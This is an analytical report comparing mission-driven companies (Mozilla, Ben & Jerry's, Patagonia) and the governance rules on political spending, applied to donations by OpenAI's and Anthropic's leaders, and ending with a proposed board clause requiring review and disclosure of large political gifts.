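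Outside pressure led Eich to resign. Baker described employees spending whole days answering protests, angry messages and violent threats. Eich phoned her on April 1 to say that he wanted to resign quickly, and she agreed that he could no longer represent Mozilla to the world. These accounts come from Mozilla, which had reason to stress that he left voluntarily, since many people were by then boycotting it for supposedly firing him, and California law limits employers' ability to punish political activity. But Eich wrote in his resignation statement, "Our mission is bigger than any one of us," and he did not publicly contradict Mozilla's accounts at the time.

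The mission may have given Eich a reason to leave, but it did not constrain his donation, which he had made six years earlier. The episode could still deter other executives from giving, because it showed that a leader can lose the top job over a small private gift made years before. They would fear a boycott, though, rather than a breach of the mission. The Manifesto did not mention donations to either side, but the same $1,000 given to the campaign against Proposition 8 would have caused Eich no trouble in 2014.

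### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the brand to campaign on issues such as military spending and gay rights. Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought it in 2000. According to Food Online (2000), the founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped Unilever would help expand the company's social role.

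Ben & Jerry's' *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) with Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary, created a board of 11. Seven members were independent directors who would choose their own successors. The investment firm Meadowbrook Lane named two more, Conopco named one, and the chief executive took the last seat. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, calls the agreement unique.

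Unilever kept control of finance and operations and had final say over the yearly business plan. It could also hire and fire the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board. The contract let the board stop the chief executive from approving marketing that damaged the brand, but no clause expressly let it order the company to publish something. The board therefore depended on a chief executive whom Unilever could replace to publish any political statement it wanted.

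The arrangement lasted about two decades without a lawsuit. In May 2021, the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Ben & Jerry's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) quotes Unilever's response at the time, which recognized the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. In June 2022, Unilever sold the rights to the brand in the West Bank without the board's consent. The independent directors sued within a week and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to groups chosen by its chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever later agreed to pay at least $20 million over ten years to an organization that supports Palestinian farmers.

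Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors next fought over what the company could say. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the company's charity filed jointly with the directors, gives the directors' account. In December 2023 the board and the company's managers drafted a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, and Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it. Unilever blocked three more statements about Gaza over the next six months. In January 2025 it stopped an Inauguration Day post about the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change because the post mentioned Donald Trump. The directors also allege that Unilever forced out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.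 No court has ruled on which account is true.

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025, saying that Unilever had silenced the company. Cohen has kept campaigning for its independence. In June 2026 he accused its new owner, Magnum, of being in the "process of destroying" the brand by preventing it from criticizing Trump (*Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, The Straits Times, 2026).

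That owner is the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off in December 2025. Within ten days of the split, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The sale contract contains no such limit. The new rules immediately ended Mittal's time as chair. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The brief quotes Unilever's former chief counsel, who had once explained that the board was permanent: "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock."

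The directors argue that disqualifying them amounts to removing them, which the contract forbids without their own written request. Magnum answers that it lawfully amended the company's bylaws. On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the plaintiffs' ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, Reuters). He held that the contract gave neither the independent directors nor the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf, and he did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments from the 2022 settlement.

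Food Online reported at the time of the sale that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The number matches the two Meadowbrook Lane seats. If those were the directors who could sue, the founders had provided for enforcement but had given the power to people other than those who eventually needed it, since no Meadowbrook director appears among the plaintiffs. Ordinary stockholder suits could not help either, because Unilever had bought all the stock.

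After the ruling, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*. It also signaled it would replace its charity. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the company had added the directors improperly and was undermining the mission's independence. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors may be outspoken, but directors who owe their seats to the owner are in a weaker position to defy it than directors who chose one another.

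The Ben & Jerry's Foundation warned in July that it could not keep operating without its money from Magnum, which said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). The original contract partly favors Magnum. It made the payments conditional on the charity's trustees not disparaging the company, and after ten years it let Unilever stop paying if it no longer found the charity's work "reasonably acceptable". Magnum also says that Mittal was abusive and fostered a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). She is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

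### Patagonia and the Holdfast Collective

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, chose an ownership structure in 2022 that left no outside owner to fight with. He, his wife and their two children had owned the whole company, then worth about $3 billion. They put all the voting stock, 2 percent of the total, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to protect the company's environmental purpose. They gave the other 98 percent, all nonvoting, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects undeveloped land. Patagonia pays Holdfast the profits it does not reinvest. It expected these payments to be roughly $100 million a year.

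Holdfast is a 501(c)(4) group, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation it may give money to political campaigns. To get this freedom, the family gave up the large tax deduction they would have received for a gift to an ordinary charity. They also owed about $17.5 million in tax on the shares that went to the trust.

*The New York Times* reported in January 2024 that Holdfast had spent $71 million of Patagonia's earnings since September 2022. Most went to environmental work such as restoring wildlife and removing dams, and some went to Democratic groups. Patagonia had already supported Democrats in 2018, when it endorsed Senate candidates Jon Tester of Montana and Jacky Rosen of Nevada because of their positions on protecting public land.

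Patagonia's mission therefore gives its owners a reason to spend on politics, and no part of the structure was meant to limit that spending. Nobody outside the Chouinards' circle seems well placed to object to a particular donation, since the family guides both the trust and Holdfast. If Holdfast gave to a candidate who voted badly on rivers but well on taxes, the trust could in theory object that the money no longer served the purpose, but relatives and close advisers would be judging one another.

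The purpose does narrow the choice of causes. The company's phrase, "Save our home planet," is broad, but a donor would struggle to use it to justify a campaign for more coal mining. Unlike the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic, it favors one side of several political disputes, but the legal form favors neither side. In 2021 the Chicago businessman Barre Seid gave his electronics company to a new group that the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo controls, and the company then sold for about $1.6 billion. Leo's group has a similar tax status to Holdfast's and broadly the opposite politics.

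### Why a detailed text was not enough

| | Mozilla | Ben & Jerry's | Patagonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political activity | The chief executive's private gift, made years earlier | Company statements about Gaza and Trump | Grants by the nonprofit that receives the profits |
| Who could act | The company's board | The independent board and the owner | The Chouinard family, through the trust and Holdfast |
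| Text they relied on | Ten principles about the internet | A sale contract that assigns the social mission to the board | An environmental purpose and a tax status that allows campaigning |
| What decided the outcome | A boycott and its effect on staff | The owner's power over bylaws and the chief executive, then a ruling on who could sue | The family's decision to give its shares away |

Ben & Jerry's had by far the most detailed text, with numbered clauses on who could remove directors and who was responsible for the brand, yet its independent directors lost their seats. Mozilla's critics had no text to support them but got the result they wanted in ten days, because they could do more harm than Mozilla could withstand. Unilever and Magnum apparently decided that a quarrel with the Ben & Jerry's board would harm them less than the statements it wanted to publish.

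The wording is still useful. The Ben & Jerry's contract helped the directors win the 2022 settlement, worth at least $25 million to causes they supported, and it is why they can still contest the eligibility rules. But they had to go to court each time, whereas the owner could quickly amend the bylaws. Patagonia avoided this problem by giving the votes to the people who wrote the purpose, but that left nobody independent to restrain them.

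### How the cases fit OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is most like Mozilla. Both are businesses under a nonprofit with a public-spirited mission, and at both a co-founder's private donation led to a boycott but no disciplinary action from the board. However, the Brockmans gave 50,000 times what Eich gave, and they gave it while Greg Brockman was running the company. Half of their money went to a group that works on AI regulation, whereas Eich's donation concerned California's marriage law, which could not affect Firefox.

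Brockman linked his political giving to OpenAI's mission, while Eich kept his donation separate from Mozilla's, so OpenAI's directors have better grounds to discuss Brockman's giving than Mozilla's directors had to discuss Eich's. But they are under less pressure to do so, because a Firefox user can switch browsers in minutes for free, and a company that has built its software on OpenAI's models can't switch that quickly or for free. Brockman kept his post through the QuitGPT boycott.

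Like Ben & Jerry's, Anthropic has a mission body that investors did not choose, has taken political positions that angered the Trump administration, and has faced a stock market listing. The Ben & Jerry's brief alleges that, in February 2025, a Unilever executive warned Stever that the board's behavior would make the coming listing of the ice cream business more difficult. New investors in Anthropic may share that concern about a company that tells them its politics could provoke the government.

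Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much stronger than Ben & Jerry's independent board, because the directors it elects oversee the chief executive, a power that Unilever kept when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Cohen and Greenfield had also sold their shares, whereas Anthropic's founders could outvote investors who tried to silence the company, without needing a court to decide who has standing to sue. This structure doesn't help when the founders' own politics depart from the mission. Ben & Jerry's offers no guidance on that problem, because its founders and independent board were on the same side.

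If the company's managers wanted to sideline OpenAI's Foundation, it would have a harder time resisting than Ben & Jerry's directors did, because its board overlaps with the company's. But two attorneys general oversee the Foundation's mission, while no public official took up the Ben & Jerry's directors' case.

Patagonia's funding of Holdfast is the nearest parallel to Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action. In each case, company money goes to a 501(c)(4) group because the leaders think the mission requires political work. Unlike Patagonia's owners, Anthropic barred its money from being used in elections. But the Chouinards had already given up their stake in Patagonia, so they no longer profit if Holdfast's candidates win, and most of Holdfast's causes, such as dams and wild land, have little effect on the price of a jacket. Anthropic's founders still own shares whose value depends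 on the rules that Public First Action campaigns for.

The size of the company may matter most. Holdfast was expected to receive about 3 percent of Patagonia's value each year. If a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's expected value, ever paid out profits at that rate to a similar group, the group would receive around $50 billion a year, more than 250 times what AI donors had given to political groups by September 2026. Patagonia's arrangement worries few people because the company is small and sells clothes. A group funded by a leading AI lab could outspend everyone else in American politics while remaining entirely faithful to the mission, and a rule like Anthropic's ban on election spending would then matter far more than it does now.

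## Rules and pressures that could hold lab leaders to safety commitments in politics

Anthropic's ban on election spending covers only its gifts to Public First Action, and the company could drop the ban for its next gift. A lasting restraint would need a rule that leaders cannot easily change, or pressure that they expect to recur. Companies, investors and regulators have tried many rules on political money, but nearly all apply to company money rather than executives' own. The main exception is in finance, where regulators have penalized firms for their executives' personal political donations for more than 30 years.

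### Publishing what the company spends

The most common rule is disclosure, and the Center for Political Accountability scores large listed companies on it every year. In its *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability*, companies can earn up to 70 points for practices such as listing gifts to super PACs and having a board committee review them. Analysts count only what a company publishes on its own website. The average score among S&P 500 companies rose from 39.8 percent in 2015 to 60.4 percent in 2025, and the number whose boards oversee political spending rose from 214 to 328.

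Investors have pushed companies to disclose their political spending by filing proposals for a vote at annual meetings. Fisch and Robertson (2025), in *Proxies for Politics*, studied these proposals from 2014 to 2023 and found that companies tended to disclose more after investors targeted them, but could not show that the proposals were the cause. They also raised the possibility that disclosure makes companies spend less on politics, but had no evidence on it. Total corporate spending on federal politics has still reached a record $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

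A high score does little to restrain a company's political spending. Meta scored 97.1 percent in the 2025 index, losing points only because no board committee has to approve its political spending. Three months later, *The New York Times* reported that the company was preparing to put $65 million into state elections. This was consistent with Meta's score, because the index measures whether a company reports its spending, not how much it spends or on whom.

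The index has not scored OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded, but both could do well without changing much. A company gets full marks on gifts to 501(c)(4) groups if it has a clear policy against using those gifts in elections. If Anthropic made its ban on such use a standing policy, it could earn those points without disclosing any gifts, including the $40 million it gave to Public First Action. The Brockmans' $50 million would not count against OpenAI, because the index covers only company funds.

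The Center for Political Accountability also publishes a stricter model code, the *CPA-Zicklin Framework for Corporate Political Spending* (2026). It requires that political spending reflect the company's interests, not those of its officers, and that a designated officer approve every payment in writing beforehand. Groups that receive company money must report to the board on how they use it. Once a year, the directors must also consider whether the positions of the candidates and groups the company funds conflict with its values. For a lab, that review would come close to a yearly check of its political spending against its mission.

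Only four S&P 500 companies have committed to the framework or said that their principles match it. One is FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility that had paid millions of dollars into a fund controlled by the speaker of the state's House, which led to a national bribery scandal. Companies may accept the strictest rules only after a scandal.

### Stockholder votes

A stockholder who wants more than disclosure can ask for a vote. In the 2026 season, the Center's partners filed its disclosure proposal at 29 companies, according to *2026 Proxy Season* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2026). Ten companies agreed to adopt some or all of it. Twelve held votes, and support averaged 31.7 percent, down from 41 percent the year before. Six used a new federal rule to leave the proposal off the ballot.

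These votes are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. Their influence comes from a board's reluctance to defy its investors, which is much weaker at a company that its founders control. If Anthropic's founders voted together against a proposal, their 50.1 percent of the general vote would defeat it even if every other stockholder supported it. If 31.7 percent of the other votes favored the proposal, it would get about 16 percent of the total.

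Even stockholders' right to make advisory proposals is uncertain. In an October 2025 speech, Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued that companies might be free to exclude all such proposals if Delaware law gives stockholders no right to make them. Fisch and Robertson quote him as saying he had "high confidence" that his staff would honor that position. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.

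Part 14 of Britain's Companies Act, *Control of political donations and expenditure*, forbids a company to give to a party or other political organization unless its shareholders first pass a resolution approving it. Parliament introduced this requirement in 2000, along with tighter disclosure rules, after Labour accepted and then returned a £1 million gift from Bernie Ecclestone, the head of Formula 1.

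*Risky business* (Prabhat and Primo, 2019) identified 95 listed companies that had given to parties between 1992 and 1998 and were still in its data after the law took effect. Only two of them kept giving, and ten companies that had not given before started, for a total of 12 donors.

The law may not explain the whole fall in company giving. Labour had replaced the Conservatives, whom British business traditionally funded, in government, and the same act capped party spending. Prabhat and Primo could not tell whether the votes or the disclosure mattered more. But no other reform discussed here has been followed by such a large fall.

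The law also had drawbacks. In the longer run, companies that had been donors lost 3 to 5 percent of their value relative to similar companies, perhaps because they had become slower to defend themselves against new regulation. Prabhat and Primo cite research finding that gifts by private companies, which the law did not cover in the same way, rose sharply compared with those by listed companies. Some of that money may have come from the same people who had previously given through listed companies.

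A British-style stockholder vote on political gifts would not work well at Anthropic, because the founders could approve any gift they proposed. At OpenAI, it would give the Foundation, as a stockholder, about a quarter of the votes. It would not apply to a president's own money at either company.

### Approval before a gift is made

Pre-clearance puts the decision with a company's lawyers or directors. Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG), a New Jersey energy company, has a detailed pre-clearance policy for gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which the Center for Political Accountability reprints in full. Two senior executives, one of them the general counsel, must approve every such gift. The company may ask the group for a letter stating the gift's purpose and certifying that the gift will not be used to influence elections in New Jersey. For gifts above $250,000, the company must notify a board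 committee and explain its reasons within one business day.

As is typical, PSEG's directors learn of a political gift only after managers have approved it. In the 2025 index, 291 companies had a board committee that reviewed direct political spending, but only a few dozen had one that approved it, and those committees usually approve a yearly budget, not each gift. He and Henisz found that companies with more board oversight lobbied more in line with their public statements, which is some evidence that review helps. There is hardly any evidence on whether approval works better.

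OpenAI could let its charity, the OpenAI Foundation, help review political gifts. Two of the Foundation's directors, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board, so they could review a gift without having worked on the company's lobbying plans. Anthropic's trustees cannot veto a gift, but the directors they elect could set up a committee that can.

A manager can avoid pre-clearance of company political spending by splitting a gift into smaller ones, paying a trade association that then pays the campaign, or having a colleague give privately. A friendly committee can also approve every request.

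California's labor code makes it harder for a lab to require its leaders to get approval before they donate their own money to political causes. Executives of listed companies routinely check with the company's lawyers before trading its shares, and few of them consider this intrusive. But companies can justify that requirement by pointing to insider trading law, whereas no law makes a lab's president accountable for how a donation affects the lab's mission.

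### A yearly report on lobbying and commitments

Investors in oil companies faced a similar mismatch between public commitments and politics. Several companies had endorsed the Paris climate agreement while belonging to trade associations that fought climate rules, so investors asked them to publish how their own climate positions compared with those of the associations.

In 2019, Shell reviewed 19 trade associations, found some misalignment on climate policy with nine and serious misalignment with one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, and left that one. BP reviewed 30 associations in 2020 and left three. Shareholders also voted for reports on climate lobbying against the board's advice, with 53 percent support at Chevron in 2020 and about 64 percent at ExxonMobil in 2021. Support was far higher than is usual for votes on political disclosure, probably because the investors asked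 about a conflict with a specific goal.

The reports made companies leave some groups, a stronger effect than any shown for the disclosure index. But each company assessed itself. Shell and BP both judged that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby in Washington, did not differ enough from their own views to justify leaving, while the French company TotalEnergies, then called Total, reviewed the same institute and quit in January 2021. A company can also publicize leaving a small association while it keeps paying a large one.

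A similar report by a lab would cover its lobbying, its gifts and the groups it funds, and compare the positions these support with its safety commitments. B Lab's standard already requires certified companies to publish positions they take through groups they fund heavily. OpenAI's report would take the safety commitments from the June 2026 policy agenda. Readers could then check whether OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the audits required by a bill the company had publicly endorsed.

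The oil reports worked as well as they did because both sides accepted the Paris agreement's temperature goal. AI safety has no equivalent, so a lab could write commitments so vague that any lobbying would fit them. A lab's report would also miss executives' private gifts unless the company included them, which none of the oil companies did.

### Limits in contracts and in agreements with the states

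A lab can put promises in an executive's contract that it couldn't easily demand through a general policy. It could ask a new president to tell the board about large political gifts, to keep the company's name out of them, and to stay out of company decisions on a law that he is privately funding a campaign against. These terms would be more likely to hold up in a California court than a ban on political gifts, because they leave him free to give. A listed company generally has to file its top executives' contracts with the SEC, so outsiders could check for such terms.

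Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have put a limit on its leaders' political activity in a contract. The board would have to enforce such a limit, and it might hesitate to fire a co-founder for giving late notice of a donation. An executive could also avoid the limit by donating through a relative or waiting until after leaving the company.

State attorneys general can set conditions when a company needs something from them. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in 2025, none of which concerned politics, and OpenAI may need their cooperation again before it sells shares. They could ask it to cover political activity in the annual progress report it must already publish on its mission, and to have a committee of independent directors review large gifts. The First Amendment limits what they can demand, so a procedural condition would be much safer than a limit on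 Brockman's giving.

Such a condition would be harder to drop than a company policy, since OpenAI would need the state's consent. But elected officials choose whether to enforce it, and a new attorney general might not. Anthropic has no such agreement that a state could amend.

### Pay-to-play rules in finance

American financial regulators penalize some firms for their executives' own political gifts. In the early 1990s, bond dealers often gave money to the state and local politicians who chose which firms would sell their governments' bonds. In 1994 the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes the rules for those dealers, adopted Rule G-37. If a dealer or one of its municipal bond professionals gives to an official who can influence that choice, the dealer may not do most bond business with that government for two years. The rule exempts gifts of up to $250 per election to candidates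 the professional can vote for.

William Blount, a bond dealer and chair of the Alabama Democratic Party, challenged the rule as a violation of free speech. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in *Blount v. SEC* (1995). The judges accepted that the rule burdened political expression but found it narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in preventing corruption. Dealers could still volunteer for campaigns, speak and spend money on their own political messages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

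In 2010 the SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers who manage money for state and local governments, such as public pension funds. If an adviser or a "covered associate" donates to an official who can influence the hiring of advisers, the adviser generally may not receive pay from that government for two years, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes to Rescind Pay-to-Play Rule for Investment Advisers* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Moves to Scrap Pay-to-Play Rule* says covered associates include executive officers, employees who solicit government clients and the people who supervise those employees. Each may give up to $350 to a candidate they can vote for and up to $150 to any other.

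The SEC's rule changed behavior, perhaps too much. Many advisers barred their employees from making any state or local political gifts, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Investment Adviser "Pay-to-Play" Rule*. The penalty is automatic, so an adviser can lose two years' pay over a small gift that nobody intended as a bribe. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who had long opposed the rule, pointed to four cases in 2022. In each, one or two people had made a single small gift, and the adviser already worked for the government involved, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Discusses Proposed Rescission of Pay-to-Play Rule*.

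On September 3, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal its pay-to-play rule for investment advisers. Its reasons included the rule's low limits and broad definition of who is covered, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026). Trading a gift for government business would remain illegal under the general ban on fraud. The rule stays in force until the SEC adopts the repeal, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026). The proposal does not affect the bond dealers' rule.

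These rules are the best precedent for restricting lab leaders' private political donations because they penalize the firm. The executive commits no offense by giving, but his colleagues have a strong reason to stop him. Thousands of financial firms already track their executives' donations, so it is reasonable to expect an employer to do so.

These rules are a weaker precedent for a rule about safety commitments. The court in *Blount* accepted a limit on speech to prevent corruption, and a gift isn't corrupt just because it contradicts a mission. The rules also cover gifts to candidates and officials, whereas the Brockmans' money went to super PACs, which courts treat as independent of candidates. The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. more than 70,000 times what an adviser's executive may give a candidate he can vote for, but a version of the SEC's rule written for AI labs would probably not have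 covered that gift. It also wouldn't normally cover a gift that an executive's wife made from her own money.

Congress could set wider limits on political giving by leaders of labs that sell to federal agencies, on the theory that a large gift to a president's super PAC may win contracts. Such a rule might survive in court as an anticorruption measure. But it would also apply to leaders who gave in favor of AI safety, so it would restrict their political activity in general rather than hold them to their safety commitments.

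### The January 6 pledges

On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election. That night, 147 Republican members of Congress still voted to reject some of the results. Within days, companies came under pressure from employees, customers and reporters to stop funding them. Marriott and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association were among the first to suspend gifts to the 147. Others, including JPMorgan Chase and Google, paused all giving by their PACs, so they did not have to single anyone out.

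Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, tracked nearly 250 companies that had promised to stop, pause or review their gifts. By its count, roughly half had not given to the objectors a year later. Many of the others had never promised to stop for good, so they could resume giving without technically breaking their word. JetBlue gave to an objector in April 2021, three months after the attack.

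Cigna, a health insurer, had promised to stop supporting politicians who hindered a peaceful transfer of power. When its PAC gave to several objectors that spring, the company said that a vote in Congress was part of the lawful process and so did not count as hindering the transfer. Like the president who defends a gift by citing the mission, Cigna interpreted its commitment in a way that allowed the donations. Microsoft's promise was much harder to reinterpret because it covered everyone who had voted to object and lasted through the 2022 elections.

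Toyota made no early pledge and became one of the objectors' largest corporate donors, giving $55,000 to 37 of them in the first months of 2021. It defended the gifts at first, stopped them in July after a critical advertising campaign and boycott threats, and resumed them in 2022. Public anger stopped the gifts within weeks, but it did not last until the next election, when the money mattered most.

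The pledges also covered only company PACs, whose gifts are small. A chief executive whose company had suspended its PAC could still donate personally to any of the 147, and research on candidates who refuse PAC money found that executives tend to give more of their own money when the PAC gifts stop.

### Whether pressure can replace rules

One argument for relying on pressure is that it appears to have worked at the labs. Staff complaints probably helped persuade Greg Brockman to withhold his second $25 million, and Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributed the decision to intense backlash. No board or public official is known to have achieved anything similar. Pressure can also influence how leaders spend their own money, which most rules do not cover, and employees can protest without the legal trouble a company would face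 for punishing a donor.

Pressure from employees may work better at an AI lab than at a carmaker. A lab depends on a few hundred researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, and many of them care more about the safety commitments than the directors do. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, told Fearn that the employees who funded the other side seemed to feel free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders." By contrast, most of the people who would write formal rules would also be bound by them.

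But people put pressure on leaders over whatever is unpopular, which may have little to do with safety. Mozilla's chief executive lost his post over a gift unrelated to the company's purpose. If a lab's president funded a campaign for safety rules that slowed a popular product, customers might turn on him for keeping to the mission. Leaders can also often wait out their critics, as Toyota did. Brockman said he had "no plans" to give more at this time, which is as open-ended as the pauses in corporate giving after January 6.

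Pressure on lab leaders also depends on disclosure. OpenAI's staff could protest Brockman's donations only because he gave to super PACs, which must disclose their donors. If he had given the same money to Build American AI, it might have stayed secret. Anthropic revealed the limits on its first gift only after a reporter asked whether the gift was legal.

On balance, the case for using pressure is stronger than the case for relying on it alone. The rules with the best record, the British vote and the oil companies' reports, forced managers to explain their politics in public at a set time, without forbidding anything. They probably worked because managers disliked having to explain themselves. A similar rule would have given OpenAI's employees a requirement to cite in May 2026, when they could only express disappointment. It would also remain in force after the next election.

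### A model clause

A board could adopt a rule along these lines:

1. The company makes no political gift above $250,000, including gifts to groups that campaign on policy, until a committee of independent directors has approved it in writing. The committee may not approve a gift that conflicts with the company's safety commitments.
2. An officer who accepts this clause gives the committee 14 days' notice before making personal gifts of more than $250,000 in a year to groups that work on elections or AI law. Money shared with a spouse counts. The officer alone decides whether to give.
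3. The committee publishes a finding on whether the recipient's positions on AI agree with the company's written safety commitments, including any that it dropped in the past year. The committee disregards the recipient's party. It has 14 days, or three if a legislature is about to vote.
4. No officer cites the company or its mission in support of a gift unless the committee has found that the two agree.
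5. Once a year, the company publishes a report that compares its lobbying, its gifts and the groups it funds with the same commitments.

The $250,000 threshold comes from PSEG and would not affect almost all employees' giving. The clause requires notice of personal gifts but not approval, because a California court might strike down a veto. A notice requirement could also be challenged as an attempt to influence employees' politics, so it applies only to officers who accept it. The reference to dropped commitments stops a company from deleting a promise shortly before breaking it.

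| | Personal gift of $25 million | Company gift of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The officer | The committee |
| Needed before payment | 14 days' notice | Written approval |
| Made public | The gift and the finding | The gift, the finding and any limits on its use |
| Cost in freedom | Some privacy, and the right to cite the mission unless the finding is favorable | Managers lose the final decision |
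| Cost in speed | Two weeks | Up to two weeks, or three days before a vote |

### What the clause would have done to Brockman's gift

Under these rules, the Brockmans' first $25 million to Leading the Future would still have gone ahead. Greg Brockman would have told the committee about the gift in 2025, and the committee would have looked for a commitment to compare it with. OpenAI did not publish its agenda on state and federal AI laws until June 2026, and the 2018 Charter doesn't mention preemption. The Charter's promise to minimize conflicts of interest would have been the most relevant line. The committee should have found that no safety commitment covered the gift, so under the fourth rule Brockman could not have told WIRED in February 2026 that his donations served the mission.

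If he had offered the second $25 million after June, the committee could have judged it against specific wording in OpenAI's agenda instead of debating what benefits humanity. The agenda supported New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future had campaigned against the act's sponsor but later endorsed the act, so the committee would have had to decide whether to judge the group by its spending or its latest statement. It would also have had to decide whether the national rules that the group wanted amounted to the comprehensive framework that the agenda required. Independent directors could reasonably have answered either question either way.

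The gift to MAGA Inc. would have been a simpler case. A super PAC that supports a president on every issue has no AI policy of its own to compare with a safety commitment, so the committee would have found no agreement between the two. Brockman could have defended the gift only as his own politics.

A two-week wait would not have hindered Brockman, since the couple had promised their money to Leading the Future over two years. The loss of freedom is more serious. A published finding against a gift would encourage staff and customers to punish the donor, and an officer might decide not to give at all. Some would welcome that in Brockman's case, but the clause would equally discourage gifts like Dario Amodei's $1 million to the Public First super PAC. It would also make gifts to 501(c)(4) groups public. An officer who found this too much could refuse to sign, and the public would learn only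 that he had refused.

The easiest way around the clause is for a spouse with separate money to donate. A donor could also lend money to a friend, who then contributes it, though federal law forbids contributions in another person's name. Or an officer could break the promise and see whether the board acts.

### What the clause would have done to Anthropic's gift

Under the clause, Anthropic's first $20 million to Public First Action would have needed the committee's approval. The committee would probably have approved it, because the group's campaign for AI laws matched the goal of legally backed safety in Anthropic's public benefit report. The clause would allow company gifts that fit the commitments, so it would not have reduced the amount of money in politics.

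It would have required Anthropic to announce its ban on election use in February instead of April, and Anthropic's side would have lost whatever it gained from the misunderstanding.

The committee could also have asked the group to report how it used the money, as the Center for Political Accountability's framework recommends. It could then have asked about the Gottheimer advertisement, and whether Anthropic's gift had freed other money for the effort to elect Bores. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could have refused the second $20 million in July.

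A two-week delay would rarely matter for a gift of this size, which pays for months of advertising. But when a legislature rewrites a bill overnight, even three days might be too long. A company that had accepted the clause would be slower than Meta, which has not, and its rivals might win a few more of these fights over several years. Prabhat and Primo suggest a similar reason why Britain's former corporate donors lost value, although they could not test it directly.

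Either board could adopt the clause at its next meeting and repeal it at the one after. At OpenAI, the Foundation could make repeal harder by insisting that the clause go into the company's certificate of incorporation, where changing it could require the Foundation's consent. At Anthropic, putting the clause in the certificate would protect it only until the founders and the trust's directors agreed to remove it.
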